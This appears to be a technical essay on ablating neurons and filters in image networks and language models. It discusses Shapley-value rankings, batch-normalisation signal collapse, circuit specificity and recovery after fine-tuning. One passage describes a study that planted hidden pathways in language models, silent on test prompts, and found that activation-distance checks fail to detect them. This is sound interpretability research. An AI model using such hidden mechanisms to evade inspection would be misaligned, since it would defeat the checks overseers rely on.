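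Llama-3.3-70B answered every question with a row of backslashes after Qin and colleagues removed seven of its neurons. It scored zero on all seven of their benchmarks, although guessing would score 25% on the general knowledge test, which offers four options per question. One benchmark accepts answers only in an exact form of words, and another checks only whether the response contains something recognisable as code. A broken image classifier still names a class and is sometimes right by luck, but a broken language model may produce no readable answer. The zeros show that the model stopped producing usable text, but not whether it also lost its knowledge of science or mathematics.

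### Where critical units come from

Critical units seem to form mainly during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ji and colleagues found that in most model families, most of the pretrained model's critical neurons remained critical after further training to follow instructions, but in Gemma 3 many were replaced. Qin and colleagues took the seven neurons identified in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and zeroed the same neurons in two earlier Llama 3 models that had only been pretrained. Perplexity rose from about 4 to more than 20 million in both.

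It is less clear why pretraining produces them. Qin and colleagues cite work that attributes very large activations to gated linear units, a common design where the MLP multiplies two expanded lists of numbers together before shrinking the result. They also suggest a connection with attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning, but leave this for future research.

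They propose several ways to prevent such dependence, including parallel pathways, dropout, and a penalty for concentrating importance in a few neurons, but they test none of them. The SqueezeNet trained with dropout still had a small critical set.

### Small sets that matter for one task

The sets described so far affect everything a model does. Much research on language models instead looks for circuits, small sets of connected components responsible for a particular behaviour. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether circuits are as specific as the idea suggests, using five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions.

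They used gradients to estimate each component's importance on each of 1,000 examples of a task, and included a component in the task's circuit if it ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. They then set the circuit to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing a random set with the same number of attention heads and MLPs. This is close to the control missing from the Inception-v3 experiment, though it matches components by type and not by layer.

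When the components were whole attention heads and MLPs, removing a circuit usually did more damage than removing the random set, though not for the logic task. But the damage was hardly task-specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits with one of the two scoring methods, and by 5.4 points more with the other. The circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLPs.

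When the components were single MLP neurons, removing a task's own circuit did far more damage than removing another task's circuit. But the neurons in a task's circuit typically made up only about 4% of those that mattered for any given example, so the model seems to use mostly different neurons for different examples of the same task. Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions with mean ablation, so the choice of replacement value made little difference here.

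The scoring method affected the results more than the task did. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23, where 0 means no shared components and 1 means identical circuits. One of those methods applied to two different tasks gave an overlap of 0.56. If the top components in a single ranking are called "the" mechanism for a task, another reasonable scoring method would probably give a different mechanism.

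Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, studied a narrower task, copying a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. In each of five models, they selected between one and nine attention heads, out of 128 to 1,152, whose removal hurt this task more than similar tasks. A simple classifier using these heads' outputs recognised such prompts with at least 99.5% accuracy. On records from another source, classifiers using only one channel of a head did worse than chance in three of the five models. Classifier accuracy measures the information a unit carries rather than the damage from removing it, but these results are further evidence that the right size of unit varies from model to model.

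### Neuron Shapley on a language model

It isn't clear that anyone has run TMAB-Shapley on the neurons of a large language model. The nearest case is the search over attention heads in *Shapley Head Pruning*.

The number of units is one obstacle. By Ji and colleagues' count, Llama-3.1-8B has 72 times as many neurons as Inception-v3 has filters. If Llama, like Inception-v3, failed after losing about 9% of its units at random, 3,000 removal orders would take about 325 million evaluations of a much larger network, compared with 4.5 million for Inception-v3. Scoring whole heads and MLPs would be easier, because the models that Li and Subramani used have between 234 and 1,188 of them, fewer than SqueezeNet's 2,976 filters.

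Redundancy may be the harder problem. Suppose a model fails after losing 9% of its neurons at random, or as soon as it has lost a particular four, as in the small Llama models. The probability that a random order removes all four before the general failure is about 0.00006. There is therefore an 84% chance that none of 3,000 orders includes the collapse that makes these neurons critical. They would still get some credit for the moderate damage from losing two or three of them, but that may not be enough to put them at the top of the ranking. A unit that breaks the model by itself, as the super weight in Mistral-7B does, would be easy to find, because about 260 of the 3,000 orders would remove it before the general failure, and the model would collapse every time.

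## What the collapse does and does not show

Removing 30 filters reduces Inception-v3's accuracy to the level of guessing. This shows that the network, with its current weights, can't classify images without this set of filters. It doesn't show that these filters are enough to classify images on their own, or that the network's ability to classify is located in them.

Even the claim of necessity applies only to the set as a whole. Removing some of the 30 filters might have done the same damage as removing them all. Qin and colleagues ruled this out for the four critical neurons of two small Llama models by testing every combination. Thirty filters have about a billion combinations, but a simpler check would take 30 evaluations, each restoring one filter while the other 29 stay removed. If accuracy stays at chance with a filter restored, the collapse doesn't depend on removing that filter.

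A test of sufficiency would keep the 30 filters and remove the other 17,186. The network would almost certainly fail, since Ghorbani and Zou found that it breaks after losing a tenth of its filters at random. A more informative test would protect the 30, remove others at random, and count how many more the network can lose before it fails. Bau and colleagues' experiment on ski resorts tested both necessity and sufficiency within one layer of VGG-16. The network could hardly recognise the class without the 20 most important filters. Those 20 were nearly sufficient by themselves, although they still depended on every earlier layer.

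The collapse does not show that the critical filters themselves distinguish the classes, which is an even stronger claim. A computer stops when you unplug it, but the power cable does none of the computing. Similarly, a filter could be indispensable because it passes on a signal that every later layer uses, while those later layers distinguish the classes.

### Three explanations

The critical filters may carry information that all later layers depend on. They may instead keep activations in the range that later layers received during training, so that removing them pushes activations outside that range. Or they may be in narrow early layers, where losing any filter does a lot of damage. These explanations can overlap, because losing part of a narrow layer could cause lost information, abnormal activations or both.

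Batch normalisation makes the second explanation plausible. At each layer it divides a channel by a standard deviation that the network stored during training. A removed filter's output no longer varies, so the next layer's sums vary less, but the network still divides them by the old standard deviation. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *Signal Collapse in One-Shot Pruning*, studied this effect in networks pruned of their smallest weights. With 80% of its weights gone, ResNet-152 had an accuracy of 0.9% on ImageNet. When they re-estimated the stored means and variances on 6,400 training images, without changing any weight, accuracy rose to 68.2%. They call the shrinking signal the root cause of such failures, but it isn't always the whole cause, since MobileNet, which scored 72% before pruning, recovered only to 43%.

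In MobileNet with 90% of its weights removed, Saikumar and Varghese measured variances below 10% of normal in the deeper layers. Removing thirty filters from Inception-v3 would normally shrink the signal much less. Its first five layers have 32, 32, 64, 80 and 192 filters. If all channels vary equally and independently and count equally in the next layer, removing five filters from each of these layers lowers the variance to about 60% of normal. A shrinking signal could therefore explain Inception-v3's collapse only if the top filters' outputs vary far more than others, or if later layers give them much more weight. Removing filters can also shift a channel's average (see the first section), and re-estimating the statistics would correct for that too.

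The same repair would be easy to try on Inception-v3. The repair can amplify a weak signal but can't restore information that no remaining filter carries, so if accuracy returned to nearly 74%, that would be strong evidence against the explanation that the information was lost. If accuracy stayed low, the result would be harder to interpret, as a much smaller network shows.

*Input-Layer Starvation* (Biswas, 2026) studied a network that sorts internet traffic into 34 types, 33 of them attacks. Its first layer has 64 filters with three weights each. Biswas pruned the network by deleting the smallest 80% of the weights in each layer, which left about 29 of the 64 filters with no weights, and then fine-tuned it by training the remaining weights a little longer. Its macro-F1, the average across classes of a score that combines precision and recall, fell from 0.542 to 0.271. When Biswas pruned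 every layer except the first, macro-F1 was 0.529, although the first layer has only 0.7% of the prunable weights.

This supports the narrow-layer explanation, although the layer could lose a tenth of its filters with a modest drop in performance. Macro-F1 was 0.487 when about 58 of the 64 filters still had at least one weight. *Convolutional Neural Network Pruning with Structural Redundancy Reduction* (2021) offers a simple model of why width matters, in which a layer works as long as its filters' contributions add up to some threshold. A layer can lose a few important filters and stay above the threshold only if it has enough others to spare.

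Biswas also found that much of the information had survived. Simple classifiers could still identify the traffic types that the pruned network no longer recognised, using the values entering its final layer. Training only a new final layer raised macro-F1 to 0.526, and re-estimating only the normalisation statistics raised it to about 0.50. But re-estimating the statistics did nothing before fine-tuning, when macro-F1 was 0.008, and Inception-v3 was not fine-tuned after its filters were removed.

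### Telling the explanations apart

Holding the outputs of 30 filters constant at once puts the network in a state that no photograph would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that many common ways of altering a network's activations push them outside their natural distribution. This is harmless if the change doesn't affect later layers, but it can also activate pathways that the network doesn't otherwise use.

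Measuring how far altered activations are from normal ones can fail to detect the problem. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways were silent on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu and Chen then altered activations to change a model's answer, for example from "he" to "she", and checked which changes had worked only through a planted pathway. In the pronoun task, distance to the nearest normal activation identified these changes less accurately than guessing, because they tended to be closer to normal than the other changes.

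A better test forced later units back into their normal ranges and checked how much of the answer survived. This test was much less reliable when every unit was within its range and only the combination was abnormal. It would also miss a shrinking signal, which stays within the normal range. Liu and Chen studied changes that produce a chosen answer rather than removals that destroy accuracy, and they found little reliance on out-of-range units in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models. Their work shows that a small distance from normal can't rule out abnormal activations as the cause of Inception-v3's collapse, but it doesn't show that they were the cause.

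A more direct test would replace each removed filter's output with its output for another, randomly chosen image instead of a constant. The replacement would have a normal mean and variance but carry no information about the current image. The combination of channels would still be unusual, so a collapse would be evidence against the range explanation but would not quite rule it out.

The table shows what each explanation predicts:

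| Test | Lost information | Abnormal activations | Narrow layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimate the normalisation statistics | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy mostly returns | Either |
| Train only a new final layer | Accuracy stays low | Accuracy partly returns | Either |
| Use outputs from another image instead of constants | Accuracy collapses | Accuracy mostly holds | Either |
| Remove random filters from the same layers instead | Accuracy mostly holds | Accuracy mostly holds | Accuracy collapses |

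### Recovery after fine-tuning

The closest experiment to fine-tuning Inception-v3 without its top 30 filters uses a different network and ranking. *Batch Normalization Tells You Which Filter is Important* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2021) ranked filters by the typical size of their output, estimated from batch normalisation's learned scale and offset. It removed the same share of filters from every layer it pruned, so its results don't depend on targeting narrow layers.

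In MobileNetV2, removing the highest-ranked 1% of filters reduced ImageNet accuracy from 72.19% to almost 10%, and removing 2% reduced it to almost zero. Removing the lowest-ranked 10% left accuracy above 30%. The choice of which filters to remove within a layer therefore matters a great deal. The highest-ranked filters also have the largest outputs, so removing them shifts the next layer's inputs most. The range explanation therefore fits this collapse as well as the loss of information does.

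Oh and colleagues then fine-tuned networks that they had pruned in four ways, at two levels of pruning:

| Filters removed | Accuracy after fine-tuning, lighter pruning | Accuracy after fine-tuning, heavier pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-ranked | 71.59% | 69.65% |
| Smallest weights | 71.50% | 69.53% |
| Random | 71.37% | 69.35% |
| Highest-ranked | 70.64% | 68.30% |

If the lighter pruning removed at least 2% of the filters, which is likely, the network's accuracy without its highest-ranked filters rose from almost zero to within 1.6 points of the original. Removing those filters still lowered accuracy by about one point more than removing the lowest-ranked ones, so their loss wasn't completely made up for.

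The fine-tuning took 80 passes through ImageNet, two thirds as many as the researchers used to train ResNet-50 from scratch. The remaining filters could have learned new roles in that time. Recovery can be much faster when the removed filters are not chosen for their importance. *Studying the Plasticity in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks using Random Pruning* (2018) found that nearly all pruning strategies, including random removal, reached their best accuracy after two passes through a tenth of the data. Retraining only the last, fully connected layers gave 57.9% accuracy, while retraining every layer gave 67%, so the recovery depended on changes throughout the network.

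*Recovering from Random Pruning* (2018) removed between a quarter and half of the filters at random and matched the best pruning methods of its time after fine-tuning. It attributed this recovery to the network's plasticity rather than the choice of filters. *Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) found that the criterion for choosing filters mattered less under random pruning. Extending fine-tuning from 25 to 100 passes lowered ResNet-50's error by 0.75 points.

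If Inception-v3 also recovered with retraining, its 30 filters would be necessary only to the particular weights that training produced, not to the architecture or the task. Recovery wouldn't show that these filters had been idle, because the others could have learned to replace them. The amount of retraining needed would be more informative than the final accuracy. If new normalisation statistics were enough, the remaining filters must already have carried most of the information. If the network needed dozens of passes through the training data, they may have had to relearn it.

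A failure to recover after fine-tuning would be ambiguous. Biswas fine-tuned his network for eight passes and it remained broken, although its weights were largely sound. The main cause was a few stored means in the first layer, which were wrong by up to 0.8 standard deviations.

One could also compute new Shapley values for the recovered Inception-v3. If it had another small set of critical filters, training would seem to make the network depend on a few filters regardless of which ones are available.

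### The top filters need not be the most damaging set

Suppose that a network has four filters, E, F, G and H (not the ones in the bandit example). E and F together add 0.6 to the network's performance, but neither adds anything without the other. G and H add 0.2 each. E and F share the 0.6 equally, so the Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the top two filters are E and F. Removing them lowers performance by 0.6. Removing E and G lowers it by 0.8, because F is useless without E.

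The referee who questioned how Ghorbani and Zou tested their scores suggested feature-selection methods as a comparison. Another option is a direct search for the most damaging set of 30 filters, but it can't try all of them because there are more than $10^{94}$ such sets. Pruning, as Oh and colleagues define it, means finding the set whose removal does the least harm, but they rank filters individually because there are also too many sets to test.

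The greedy search described earlier solves the example with E, F, G and H by removing E or F first and then G or H. But it fails when filters can substitute for each other. In the three-filter network from the first section, where A and B are interchangeable, a greedy search for two filters removes C first, after which removing either A or B makes no difference. The resulting loss is 0.3, whereas removing A and B would have produced a loss of 0.6. The four critical neurons in each of the small Llama models pose a similar problem. Removing any one of them barely changes perplexity, so a greedy search is unlikely to choose it.

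A compromise would be to take the top 10 filters in the Shapley ranking and test whether swapping any one of them for a filter outside the set does more damage. The top 10 is a better starting point than the top 30 because removing 30 filters already reduces accuracy to chance, which leaves no room for more damage. Testing every swap takes about 172,000 evaluations, roughly 4% of the number in the Shapley run. If no swap did more damage, that would be good evidence for the ranking, though a more damaging set could still differ from the top 10 by several filters.

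The case for Shapley values is stronger when the aim is to divide credit among filters. You can't tell from a damaging set how much each filter contributes, and you can't add up the sets found for different performance measures as you can Shapley values.

### Interactions that a score hides

E and F need each other, whereas A and B replace each other. One score per filter can't express this difference, and averaging can even hide an interaction behind a score of zero, as a referee warned. The interaction between two filters $i$ and $j$ in a coalition $S$ that contains neither is

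$$I_{ij}(S) = V(S \cup \{i,j\}) - V(S \cup \{i\}) - V(S \cup \{j\}) + V(S)$$

This is the sum of the losses from removing each filter alone, minus the loss from removing both. It is 0.6 for E and F and −0.6 for A and B. It is 0.4 for the pair in the first section that does harm only when one filter is present without the other, even though both filters score zero.

The referee who suggested feature selection also mentioned the Banzhaf interaction index, which averages $I_{ij}(S)$ over all coalitions with equal weight. For Inception-v3 that average would be almost uninformative, because nearly every coalition lacks about half of the filters, and a network missing that many fails with or without $i$ and $j$. An average over lightly damaged networks would be more useful. The top 100 filters form only 4,950 of the 148 million pairs, and measuring their interactions would show which critical filters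 depend on each other and which are backups.

### Concentrated scores and concentrated damage

Ghorbani and Zou describe the Shapley values as very sparse and support this with the removal experiment. But whether a few filters hold most of the score and whether removing a few filters does most of the damage are separate questions. Three invented networks show how the answers can differ. Each has 1,000 filters in a single layer, and $V$ is either 1 or 0:

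| When $V$ is 1 | Share of total score held by the top 10 | Loss from removing the top 10 | Average loss from removing 10 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 filters work | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| At least one of 20 particular filters works | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| All of 10 particular filters work | 100% | 1 | about 0.1 |

When a network needs every filter, all the scores are equal, but removing any one filter destroys performance. In the network with 20 interchangeable filters, those 20 account for the entire score, and removing any 19 of them does no harm. Only the network that needs 10 particular filters has both concentrated scores and damage that depends on which filters are removed.

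The concentration of scores is the share of the total that the top $k$ filters hold:

$$C_k = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{top } k}\phi_i}{V(N) - V(\emptyset)}$$

If all scores were equal, the top 30 filters of Inception-v3 would hold 0.17% of the total score. Truncation leaves part of the total unassigned, so the divisor in $C_k$ should then be the sum of the recorded scores. Some filters rank highly because of sampling error, which inflates $C_k$. Ranking the filters with half of the removal orders and adding up their scores from the other half avoids this. $C_k$ can exceed 100% if many filters have negative scores.

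For damage, one can compare the removal curve with the layer-matched control described earlier. Let $V_{\text{top}}(k)$ be the performance after removing the top $k$ filters, and $V_{\text{matched}}(k)$ the average performance after removing their random substitutes. The average gap over the first $K$ removals is

$$G_K = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[V_{\text{matched}}(k) - V_{\text{top}}(k)\right]$$

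A large gap means that the ranking finds unusually important filters within their layers. A gap near zero means either that both removals do little damage or that the layers are so fragile that losing any filters destroys the network. The curves show which of these is the case.

Measuring both quantities would also clarify the dropout experiment. SqueezeNet's scores were closer to zero after training with dropout, but removing the top 30 filters still destroyed its accuracy. The scores could be closer to zero because a few filters account for more of the total, which would raise $C_k$, or because large positive and negative scores no longer cancel, which would lower $C_k$.
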